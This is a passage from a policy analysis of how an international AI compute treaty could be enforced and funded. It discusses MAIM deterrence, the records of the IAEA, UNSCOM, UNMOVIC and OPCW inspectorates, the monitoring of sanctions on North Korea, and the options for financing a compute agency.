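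Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says. Most agreements leave this unspoken, but Scher and colleagues prefer to write it down so that the threat is clear and limited. They cite precedents including the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors, and the Israeli and US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Iranian case is a mixed precedent at best, because fifteen months later the IAEA's board still found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

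### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers can restrain one another without joint authorisation. A state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because large data centres are hard to protect.

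The measures Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks, which they consider probably unnecessary. Each government decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable, without having to prove a breach, publish its reasons or submit to a review, all of which Article XII would require. MAIM is meant for projects that could shift the balance of power. Against smaller actors, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on chip tracking and export controls, so the threat of sabotage would do little about 2,000 chips in C.

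Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) accept that the arrangement needs maintenance. They say governments should explain in advance what they would respond to, build large data centres away from cities and agree not to shield them from attack. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, and joint off-switches could eventually replace sabotage by one side. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. Those forms come close to a treaty, though one that grows out of mutual threats.

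#### The danger of escalation

The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that China and the United States, the two leading AI states, both have nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a government that feared for its sovereignty might risk even nuclear war to stop a rival. Mistakes are also likely. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have progressed, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

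Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that clear warnings and graduated steps should make a panicked attack less likely. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND call such threats "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say that description fits the attempt to gain total dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that racing also raises the risk of escalation, but still counts escalation as a real drawback of deterrence. It adds that better hardware and algorithms will probably make any such regime temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja explain persuasively why states would be tempted to attack, but they are less persuasive on whether an open doctrine of sabotage would make leaders more willing to do so.

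Critics also doubt that the threat would be clear enough. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where the attack that triggers a response is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI research that runs without human involvement as a comparable line. They add that vague threats can also work, since the United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure might bring a nuclear response. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, objects that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months or years.

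Rehman and colleagues also object that a state loses its project whether it gives up voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue. Suppose giving up is worth nothing, success is worth V, and sabotage causes a loss of K in wasted money and damage. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, continuing is worthwhile when (1 − q) × V exceeds q × K. At q = 90%, this requires V to be more than nine times K, and a government that expects lasting dominance may well believe it is. To deter such a government, rivals would have to raise K by threatening things other than its AI project, which would bring them closer to war.

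Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't stop a project. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods. If it shielded its sites and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps", which are the escalation that the critics fear.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy*, by Frelinger and Mueller of RAND (2026), proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that fewer states are tempted to attack it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, would treat heavily protected data centres as a provocation. Under a compute treaty, that protection would matter less if the host state had already admitted inspectors and accepted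 a way to switch the chips off.

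## Should the enforcing body be standing or ad hoc?

The inspectors whom a host state agrees to admit could work for a standing body or an ad hoc one. A standing body, such as the IAEA, has permanent staff, a regular budget and a mandate with no end date. An ad hoc body is set up for one case or a limited time.

Supporters of a standing body say it has trained staff, knowledge of earlier cases and a routine of visits that makes one more inspection unremarkable. Supporters of an ad hoc body say governments can create it quickly, write its mandate to fit the problem and leave out any state that would obstruct the work.

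Even if governments create an ad hoc body quickly, its inspectors may arrive after a training run has finished. The UN Special Commission for Iraq (UNSCOM) had its first inspection team in the country within two months of its creation in 1991, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC. If governments set up a similar commission when evidence of the training run in the hypothetical state C arrives on day ten, inspectors working at UNSCOM's pace would reach C around day 70. A run to 10^24 FLOP would have finished weeks earlier, and a run to 10^25 would be about half complete.

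Inspectors who are already employed can deploy faster. In September 2013 the Security Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has permanent inspectors, approved a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. OPCW staff arrived in Damascus four days later. At that pace, inspectors would reach C on day 14, one day before the shorter run ends.

### Two inspectorates in Iraq

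Iraq offers an unusually direct comparison, because a standing body and an ad hoc one worked there side by side with similar powers.

The IAEA, a standing body, regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s but missed a large secret weapons programme. The agency had also developed slowly. Belfield points out that states took thirteen years from its founding to settle on a model inspection agreement.

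After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time. It assigned the nuclear programme to the IAEA, and chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles to UNSCOM. With these powers the IAEA did much better. The Arms Control Association, a US research group, concludes that the agency uncovered and dismantled most of the nuclear programme despite Iraq's attempts to mislead it. The agency's earlier failure was therefore probably due more to its narrow mandate than to its being a standing body.

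UNSCOM also achieved a lot. It supervised the destruction of Iraq's declared chemical weapons, which took about three years, and uncovered enough evidence of a hidden biological weapons programme to make Iraq admit to it in 1995. Its task was arguably harder than the IAEA's, because a biological weapons programme needs neither large plants nor rare materials.

But UNSCOM had the weaknesses of a body that nobody expected to last. Governments lent it almost all its staff. Team leaders had three days of training, and other inspectors learned on the job. Countries sent some of their best experts at first and less experienced people later. Many observers came to believe that the United States controlled the commission, and for a time Iraq refused to admit American inspectors. Council members had expected the work to take about a year, so planners apparently gave little thought to storing evidence,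 and some documents went missing.

In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). It hired its own staff, bought most of its own equipment and gave every inspector several weeks of training. It also kept a roster of outside specialists it could call up at short notice, which UN News' *Iraq* puts at 350 experts from more than 50 countries. UNMOVIC had time for this because Iraq didn't let its inspectors in until November 2002.

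Over the next four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned weapons programmes. Investigators who searched the country after the US-led invasion of March 2003 found no significant stockpiles either. UNMOVIC was an ad hoc body, but by then it had trained staff, written procedures and its own sources of information, and this preparation seems to have mattered more than its legal form.

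The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) reports that the Council closed both UNMOVIC and the IAEA's special office for Iraq in June 2007. The Council encouraged governments to keep up the expertise, but there was no longer an organisation to call on the specialists on UNMOVIC's roster. The IAEA, by contrast, still had its headquarters, its staff and an ordinary inspection agreement with Iraq. Between 2003 and 2006, when it couldn't carry out most of its work for the Council, it had still checked the nuclear material at Iraq's main research complex.

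### Who used chemical weapons in Syria?

Since it began work in 1997, the OPCW has verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile its members have declared, the last of them in the United States in 2023. But when chemical attacks continued in Syria after 2013, its investigators could establish only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a temporary team of UN and OPCW experts, to identify those responsible for chemical weapons attacks in Syria. It attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State. In October and November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to extend the team's mandate, and the team closed.

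The members of the OPCW, none of which has a veto, then voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the organisation's own staff identify who had carried out chemical attacks. By early 2024 the team they set up had attributed five attacks to the Syrian government and one to Islamic State.

The attack on Douma in April 2018 came after the joint team had closed and before the OPCW's new team existed. The OPCW did not attribute the attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023. The Syrian government refused to admit the new team, which had to rely on satellite images, witnesses and samples from earlier investigations.

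Placing the investigation in a permanent body protected it from a veto but didn't get investigators into Syria. The OPCW still existed, however, when President Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let its experts visit suspected sites, including some that Syria had never declared.

### Watching sanctions on North Korea

From 2009, a UN panel of eight experts reported on how well states enforced the sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year and did so unanimously until March 2024. That month, 13 members voted for renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

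The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that Russia's representative said the panel had become biased and spent its time on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. The US representative replied that the panel had recently begun to report on Russia's own violations. *Russia's Veto*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the vote as arguably the third step in a systematic campaign against the sanctions.

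In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and several European states, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Because Russia can't veto its work, the team has been able to report on Russia at length. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* summarizes the team's September 2026 report on North Korean workers abroad. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

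These wide ranges show how little access the coalition has. Its highest estimate of the number of workers is almost three times its lowest. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) relies on public sources and information the eleven governments already had. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the team, so its members can hardly expect to visit the workplaces. The team warned 35 countries before it published and included any new information they sent back. A coalition on compute could do the same, which would let governments correct mistakes or act against an operator before facing public criticism.

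The coalition also struggles to be accepted as neutral. North Korea calls it a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). North Korea would probably reject any critical body, but governments with no stake in the dispute may also trust the UN more than eleven Western states and their allies. The members have urged the Security Council to restore the old panel, so they evidently regard their team as a substitute.

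### Renewal as the weak point

| Body | Type | Mandate | Results | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Standing, since 1957 | Check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons | About 3,000 checks a year; missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 | No end date |
| UNSCOM | Ad hoc, 1991 | Find and destroy Iraq's banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles | Destroyed chemical weapons; exposed the biological programme | Left before US and British bombing in 1998 |
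| UNMOVIC | Ad hoc, 1999 | Finish UNSCOM's work and monitor Iraq | 731 inspections; found no revived programmes | Left before the invasion in 2003; closed in 2007 |
| OPCW | Standing, since 1997 | Verify the ban on chemical weapons | Verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles | No end date |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | Ad hoc, 2015 | Identify who used chemical weapons in Syria | Attributed six attacks | Lapsed after vetoes in 2017 |
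| OPCW identification team | Part of a standing body, since 2018 | Same task, for attacks not yet attributed | Attributed six attacks by early 2024 | No annual renewal |
| UN panel on North Korea | Renewed every year from 2009 | Report on breaches of sanctions | Regular reports for 14 years | Lapsed after a veto in 2024 |
| MSMT | Coalition, since 2024 | Same task, outside the UN | Reports that include Russian and Chinese breaches | Lasts as long as its members want |

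Russia could close the joint team for Syria and the North Korea panel by veto because their mandates expired unless the Security Council renewed them. UNMOVIC's mandate had no expiry date, so a veto could block the commission's closure but not cause it. Regular renewal is risky even with few opponents. If each annual vote had a 95% chance of success, a body would have only about an even chance of being renewed 14 times in a row.

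A compute treaty could create a temporary investigative body that continues until a majority votes to end it. But such a body can outlive its usefulness, as UNMOVIC did when it lasted four years after its inspectors left Iraq.

These cases can't show which type works better, because governments tend to use them for different problems. Most IAEA and OPCW inspections take place in states that accept them, while ad hoc bodies often deal with governments that are already hiding something.

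### What do treaty counts show?

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, published by Uppsala University in June 2026) attempts to compare inspection systems quantitatively, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties dated 1959 to 2015. The paper came out of a two-day research event, so it is a first look at the data.

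In some of the mechanisms, states inspect one another. Others use institutional inspectors, who work for a new or existing organisation. Institutional inspectors appear in fewer than half of the multilateral mechanisms (47.4%) and in 4.9% of the bilateral ones. If the two groups make up all 99 mechanisms, these percentages correspond to 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones.

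Andersson Sundén and his co-authors attribute the difference to the number of states involved. Two governments can inspect each other, but among 40 there would be 1,560 combinations of inspector and inspected state. A common secretariat avoids this, and governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as politically motivated. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect one another.

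These are good reasons to expect a compute treaty with many members to have its own inspectors. But the counts show what negotiators wrote, not how well it worked. An inspection right that nobody has used counts as much as one used every week. States may also have chosen institutions mainly where they already expected to cooperate. Since each treaty contributes three mechanisms on average, a few detailed treaties could account for much of the pattern.

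To measure effectiveness, researchers would need to know how often members cheated and how often inspectors caught them, but successful cheating leaves no record. The figures also compare organisations against mutual inspection, rather than standing bodies against ad hoc ones. A database of treaties would presumably leave out UNSCOM and the joint team for Syria, since both rested on Security Council resolutions.

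### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for AI, structured like the OPCW. Its main tool would be a Global AI Monitoring Network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, and would visit others when a member asked or the data looked unusual.

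The most original part is that certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. No state has requested one over chemical weapons, whether or not the suspected country had a protector, so that record fits their explanation but can't confirm it. Automatic triggers would help either way, because they remove the diplomatic friction of making a request.

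How well triggers work depends on the data. The cluster in C uses about 2.5 megawatts plus cooling. In a country with an average demand of 20,000 megawatts, that is about one part in 8,000, so the cluster would not show up in national grid figures. It might show up in meter readings from individual buildings, but C's electricity companies hold those. A trigger that reacted to every unusual reading would also cause many false alarms.

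A mismatch between two sets of records would be a better trigger. The UN used a similar system in Iraq from 1996. Both the supplier and Iraq had to report any sale of equipment with possible military uses. Inspectors compared the reports, then checked the equipment at the border and again where Iraq had installed it. UNMOVIC considered this system an enormous benefit. For compute, a recorded sale like the one to the firm in B could be the trigger if the chips were still missing from the register after, for example, 30 days. Inspectors would then have to ask where the chips were, and could visit once they had an address.

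Someone still has to choose the 30 days and the number of chips. Members who fear inspections would press for loose thresholds, and operators who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. A technical committee could adjust them, with a vote only if a majority of members objected. Even a well-designed trigger only starts an inspection, and C could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

### A standing core with temporary coalitions

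Several of these bodies were already part standing and part ad hoc. The IAEA worked in Iraq under a special mandate, and UNMOVIC combined a small permanent office with specialists on call. In a deliberate hybrid for compute, a standing technical body would keep the chip register, inspect sites and issue findings. For each serious breach, willing states would form a coalition to take measures such as cutting off chip supplies or freezing assets.

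One of the proposals in *International AI Institutions* leans towards separating findings from measures. Gutierrez suggests a permanent secretariat that can issue "red notices" about dangerous AI, a forum in which states decide by supermajority, and an arbitration board where developers can contest a notice. Enforcement against chemical weapons already separates the two. In January 2018, France and more than 20 other governments formed a partnership to share evidence on chemical attacks and publish the names of people under sanctions for them, while the OPCW continued to investigate.

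A technical body is suited to inspecting and reporting, and a coalition of states to enforcing the rules. The technical body can't order a company to do anything, but the government of the country where the company is located can. Coalition members have influence over trade but also have interests of their own, so others will find a report of a breach more credible if it comes from the technical body. States that would never join a body with the power to punish them might accept one that only inspects and reports.

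The standing part could be large or small. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which an international body or another state examines activities itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as a national regulator. Inspecting states will usually prefer direct verification because it gives them better information, while inspected states will prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets. A sensible mixture for C would have its regulator handle ordinary declarations and international inspectors investigate when records conflict.

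A standing body can still lose experienced staff. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that it is already losing expertise as a result. Under such a limit, at least one in seven of the employees it covers must leave in an average year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that the inspection procedures of 1997 still largely fit chemical weapons, which have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. So the standing body would need the power to revise its technical procedures without renegotiating the treaty.

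Coalitions need preparation too. The MSMT's members took more than five months to set it up after the UN panel closed, which is longer than the run to 10^25 FLOP in C. Governments would have to name contacts and agree on a list of possible measures in advance. A pause in training couldn't wait for a coalition, so the treaty itself would have to authorise it.

### Handing over the evidence

The hybrid has a weak point where the inspectors' work ends and the coalition's begins, because each side has reasons to withhold information.

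After the 2003 invasion, the United States and its allies ran their own search for weapons, the Iraq Survey Group. UNMOVIC still had the legal mandate but couldn't enter the country. In his last briefing, its acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Security Council that documents held by the Iraq Survey Group might have settled some of the remaining questions, according to the United Nations. UNMOVIC had also lost track of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment it had once monitored. The Council closed the case largely on the basis of a letter from the US and British governments. Russia abstained, partly because UNMOVIC had never certified that the case was finished.

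Inspectors can also have trouble sharing what they find with the coalition. C may have let them copy customer records and operating logs on the condition that they kept these secret. If the inspectors passed the files to a coalition that included C's commercial rivals, C and others would declare less next time. But if they passed on only a conclusion, B's courts might refuse to enforce an order based on evidence that no judge had seen.

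A treaty could settle in advance what the coalition receives. For the undeclared cluster, a signed report with the address, the number of chips and their serial numbers would probably be enough. The logs could stay where outsiders can test them but not copy them. Harack and colleagues propose data centres in neutral countries for confidential checks of this kind, but caution that securing these centres is an unsolved problem. The OPCW's members took a simpler approach in 2018, when they created the identification team and told it to preserve its evidence and share it with a UN body that prepares cases for the courts.

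### Acting against some states and not others

A coalition forms only when enough governments want to act. Suppose the standing body finds ten equally serious breaches, five in countries with a powerful ally and five in countries without one. If coalitions penalize one breach in the first group and four in the second, half of all breaches are penalized. But the risk of a penalty is 20% for a country with a powerful ally and 80% for a country without one.

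Such a pattern would eventually damage the inspections as well. Governments without a powerful ally would notice that findings led to penalties mainly for them, and they would have a reason to stop admitting inspectors. Neutral technical work can't make up for selective enforcement, because governments fear the penalties.

The treaty could reduce the problem by attaching a minimum consequence to every confirmed breach. For example, exporters might have to suspend chip shipments to the site's owner until inspectors reported that it was complying. Coalitions could add measures but couldn't waive the minimum. The standing body could also publish every finding in the same form, together with each member's response, so that a government that wanted to protect an ally would have to do so openly.

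### When inspectors have to leave

Threats of force can help inspectors get in. UNMOVIC's staff concluded that even limited success in Iraq had depended on military, political and economic pressure, especially from the permanent members of the Security Council. Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002 while the United States was preparing for war.

The actual use of force has usually halted inspections. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and never returned. Nobody inspected Iraq for almost four years, during which it worked on missiles that the UN had banned. UNMOVIC's inspectors left days before the invasion of 2003. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors within weeks.

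Governments can also shut out standing bodies, as the Iranian case shows, and North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in both 2002 and 2009. Harack and colleagues advise designers to assume that a host state can always seize a site on its territory. But the IAEA still exists after an expulsion, so it can resume its work when a government lets it back in.

A long gap in inspections would be a serious problem for rules on compute. Iraq went nearly four years without inspections. In that time, the 2,000 chips in C could perform about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Bombing might destroy the chips, but if the operator had already moved them or copied the model, no inspectors would be there to find out.

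A hybrid can lower this risk by keeping the inspectors separate from the coalition. The standing body would employ its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments, and it would refuse to collect information for military targeting. C might still doubt this separation. Iraq accused UNSCOM's inspectors of gathering intelligence for hostile use, and the accusation was hard to rebut because UNSCOM depended on a few governments. The coalition could also promise not to use force while inspectors had full access, which would give C a reason to let them stay.

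Chips that need a current licence to run would offer some protection if the standing body's inspectors withdrew. The body could stop renewing the licences that day, and with weekly licences the cluster would go idle within seven days. This would work only if the chips already required licences when the crisis began.

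## Who would pay?

If an agency starts hiring inspectors only after a breach, they will arrive too late to stop a 15-day training run, so governments have to pay for inspectors even in years when nobody breaks the rules. Other costs arise only after a breach, and some could be larger than the agency's whole budget.

| Cost | Example from the hypothetical case | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
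| Routine monitoring | Staff keep the chip register and compare it with sales records | Members of the treaty body |
| Inspections | A team flies to C and counts 2,000 chips | The treaty body, sometimes the inspected state |
| Enforcement measures | Exporters lose sales when they stop supplying C | The states and companies that take the measure |
| Losses of third states | A hospital in a fourth country loses cloud services that it rented in C | Whoever suffers them |
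| Compensation for mistakes | The firm in B loses $3.6 million in rent during a wrongful 30-day pause | Often the victim, unless a treaty says otherwise |

Members can set a yearly budget for monitoring and inspections, but not for the other costs, because one dispute might cost nothing and the next billions.

### How much would inspectors cost?

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén et al.) reports that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 200 inspectors $105,000 each, the middle of the lower range, would cost $21 million a year. Paying them $500,000 each, the bottom of the engineers' range, would cost $100 million. A mixed staff is more likely, because most of the work on compute is counting chips and checking records, which doesn't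 require a top engineer. At the same rates, pay for 150 ordinary inspectors and 50 engineers would come to about $41 million a year.

Pay is only part of the cost. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors and plans to spend €33.2 million on verification in 2026. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about $380,000 per inspector, more than three times an inspector's pay, because it also covers costs such as travel, equipment and support staff. At the same rate, the 200 ordinary inspectors would cost about $76 million. A compute agency would also have to develop tools that the OPCW doesn't need, such as secure data centres for repeating a developer's work.

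It is also unclear whether 200 inspectors would be enough. Under the 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a single Soviet factory. At that ratio, 200 inspectors could watch six sites. Staffing even one post day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave. One such post at each of the world's 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would require roughly 1,700 to 6,600 inspectors and cost $176 million to $696 million in pay alone.

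Occasional visits are much cheaper than keeping inspectors on site. If teams of four each made 20 visits a year, 200 inspectors could make 1,000 visits. The budget therefore depends heavily on what the rule requires inspectors to check. Occasional visits are enough to check where chips are, but until better technology exists, checking what the chips do may require someone to stay on site.

### A levy on chips

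These sums are small for the chip industry. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026. If sales stayed at that level, a 0.1% levy would raise about $356 million a year.

| Item | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Pay for 200 inspectors at $105,000 | 21 |
| OPCW verification, 2026 | 38 |
| OPCW, whole budget, 2026 | 95 |
| Pay for 200 inspectors at $500,000 | 100 |
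| IAEA nuclear inspections and related work, 2026 | 194 |
| Levy of 0.1% on Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 356 |
| IAEA, whole regular budget, 2026 | 496 |

The levy would add about $31 to the price of an H100 and raise nearly four times the OPCW's budget, or almost twice what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification. Finding enough money is therefore not the main obstacle to a compute agency, but finding money that no single government can cut off is much harder.

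Nvidia is a US company, so the agency would need the US government to collect the levy or let someone else collect it. If Congress could withhold the money, the levy would be little more than a US contribution. A levy on one company would also miss Chinese chips and the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Including the Google and Amazon chips would require agreement on their value, because the companies don't sell them.

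A levy on chip sales would also give the agency a financial reason to prefer more chips, because its income would rise and fall with the trade it is supposed to control. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. If the council halved production and prices stayed the same, it would halve the agency's income from the levy, but inspectors would still have as many existing chips to check.

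An annual licence fee would avoid this problem. At $10 per chip, the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data would bring in $202 million a year, whether or not anyone bought new ones. The agency would collect less than that, because Epoch couldn't trace all of those chips to an owner. A fee on declared chips also gives owners a reason not to declare them, but a weak one at this level, since the firm in B would pay $20,000 a year on a cluster that earns about $44 million in rent.

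### Compulsory contributions

Most international bodies rely on assessed contributions instead. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed collecting about €439 million from members for 2026, of which €172 million was for nuclear verification. To set each member's share, the IAEA starts from the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income, and adjusts for differences in membership. The largest payer has a basic share of 25%, compared with 22% at the UN.

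The IAEA divides the cost of verification among its members on a separate scale. For decades many members, most of them poorer, paid less than their normal share, and richer members covered the difference. The IAEA began phasing out this discount in 2006, over as long as 25 years for some members. In 2026 the last group still pays 88% of its normal share. A compute treaty might need similar discounts to persuade countries like C to join, but negotiators should expect them to last.

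If countries' contributions were based on chips, the United States would pay for most of the agency, because US companies own most of the world's AI compute. It could then stop most of the agency's work by not paying. Basing contributions on chips may still look fairer than basing them on income, because the countries with the most to inspect would pay the most.

Large payers have a lot of power even with lower shares. In The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA heads, and John Carlson write that the United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's budget and have increasingly paid late. They call the delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence what the agency works on. In June 2026 the IAEA's head warned that the agency had money for operations only until mid-August. More than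 half of the members had not yet paid, according to the EU's statement to the agency's board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

The IAEA's only penalty for late payment is that a member more than two years in arrears loses its vote in the governing bodies. Tilemann and Carlson think this has been enough to prevent long defaults. But a government can pay many months late without penalty, and for an AI compute agency that may have to stop a two-week training run, a few months without inspectors would be as bad as a permanent default.

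#### The UN runs short of cash

The UN's finances in 2025 and 2026 show how much damage one large debtor can do. The UN reported that by 30 September 2025, 57 members owed $1.87 billion of the year's $3.5 billion in compulsory contributions, and the United States alone owed $1.5 billion. By then the UN had borrowed its entire working capital fund, the reserve that covers gaps between payments.

UN members approved a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, and largely accepted a proposal to cut almost 19% of staff posts, according to IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

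The cuts didn't solve the problem, because the UN still couldn't collect what members had agreed to pay. The UN reported that its management chief, Catherine Pollard, told members in May 2026 that the regular budget had cash only until mid-August. The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026) describes the finance chief's plan to pay for September's meeting of world leaders by stopping other payments. China's payment of $641 million and the United States' payment of $725 million arrived just in time, in September. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that members still owed $1.46 billion at the end of that month, and that one state owed more than 90% of it.

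An accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even if it had never received that money. Suppose members owe $100 million but pay only $80 million, and the UN spends all of it. Under the rule, the missing $20 million counted as unspent, so the UN took $20 million off the members' next bills and lost the same amount again. The General Assembly changed the rule in mid-2026, 80 years after adopting it (Onmanorama, 2026).

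The OPCW has a milder version of the same problem. Most of its past "cash surplus" was money that members paid too late for the organisation to use that year (OPCW, 2025). In November 2025, its members had to decide what to do with €3.4 million left from 2023. They also called on 32 states in arrears to pay.

A compute treaty could let its agency keep late payments and build up a reserve. The OPCW aims to hold €8 million to €9 million, which would cover five or six weeks of spending. That is longer than the shorter run in C but much shorter than the delays at the UN. If the largest member owed 25% of the budget and could pay a year late, the agency would need a reserve of about three months' spending to keep operating until the payment arrived.

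### When one of two payers stops

The draft by Scher and colleagues depends on far fewer governments for funding. Only members of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget, and they would decide how to divide the cost.

Suppose the Coalition Technical Body's annual budget is $200 million, close to what the IAEA spends on verification, and the United States and China each owe half. If the United States stopped paying, China's half, paid in January, would keep the body running until the end of June. A five-week reserve would extend that to early August.

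Taking away a member's vote for not paying, as the IAEA does, wouldn't work here. If the United States lost its vote, China would decide everything alone, and the United States would probably leave. If China paid the whole bill, Americans would doubt the inspectors' neutrality. Either government could also leave the inspectors short of money without breaking its promise to pay, by refusing to approve the next budget. The treaty could prevent this by continuing the previous year's budget until both governments agree on a new one.

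Other provisions of the draft would give both governments a reason to keep paying. If the technical body closed, nobody could approve chip transfers or monitor factories, so the chip trade would stop if members obeyed the rules. The United States would save $100 million by not paying, but it would risk an industry in which Nvidia alone earns about $356 billion a year from data centres. China exports fewer AI chips, so it would have less to lose.

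This is a strong incentive for a government that wants the treaty to survive, but a much weaker one for a government that is preparing to leave and would ignore the production rules anyway. Both powers would have their own inspectors and intelligence services, so they might tolerate a poor technical body. Countries without such services would then lose their main source of information.

More payers would reduce the risk. With at least four, none would have to cover more than a quarter of the budget. But a government that pays will want a say in how the agency spends the money, and the draft gives other members no seat on the council. Japan or Germany might reasonably refuse to contribute on those terms.

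### Voluntary gifts

When compulsory payments fall short, agencies look for donors. In its plans for 2025, the IAEA listed €160.8 million of operational work as "unfunded", meaning that the work had no money in the regular budget and would depend on donations. This was 21% of the agency's planned resources.

Tilemann and Carlson trace this dependence partly to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors. In the 1980s the group began to insist that UN bodies' budgets grow no faster than inflation, and later that they not grow at all. Some of the same governments then paid extra for the programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a major donor to the IAEA, and China has become a significant one.

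A donor can thus influence an agency's priorities without winning a vote. Suppose the United States offered a compute agency $20 million for inspections in Asia and nobody offered money for inspections in North America. The agency could carry out every inspection honestly and still look biased, because it would find breaches mainly in Asia. It could instead require all gifts to go into a common fund, but donors would probably give less if they couldn't choose how their money was spent.

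Voluntary contributions are more useful for unexpected tasks. The OPCW uses them to pay for most of its work in Syria, and its members added €438,498 for 2026 from money left over from 2023. They also agreed to review during 2026 whether the mission needed more from the regular budget. A compute agency could likewise use voluntary contributions to investigate a new kind of hidden cluster until its members approved regular funding.

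### Charging the inspected party

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states that have chemical weapons or the factories that made them must pay for their own verification, unless the OPCW's council decides otherwise. The principle is attractive because countries that never had such weapons don't pay for checks on those that did. But the OPCW expects only €247,835 from these payments in 2026, about 0.3% of its budget. Its members have destroyed their declared stockpiles, so there is little left to charge for. Companies will keep using AI chips for much longer, so charges on data centres would be a steadier source of income.

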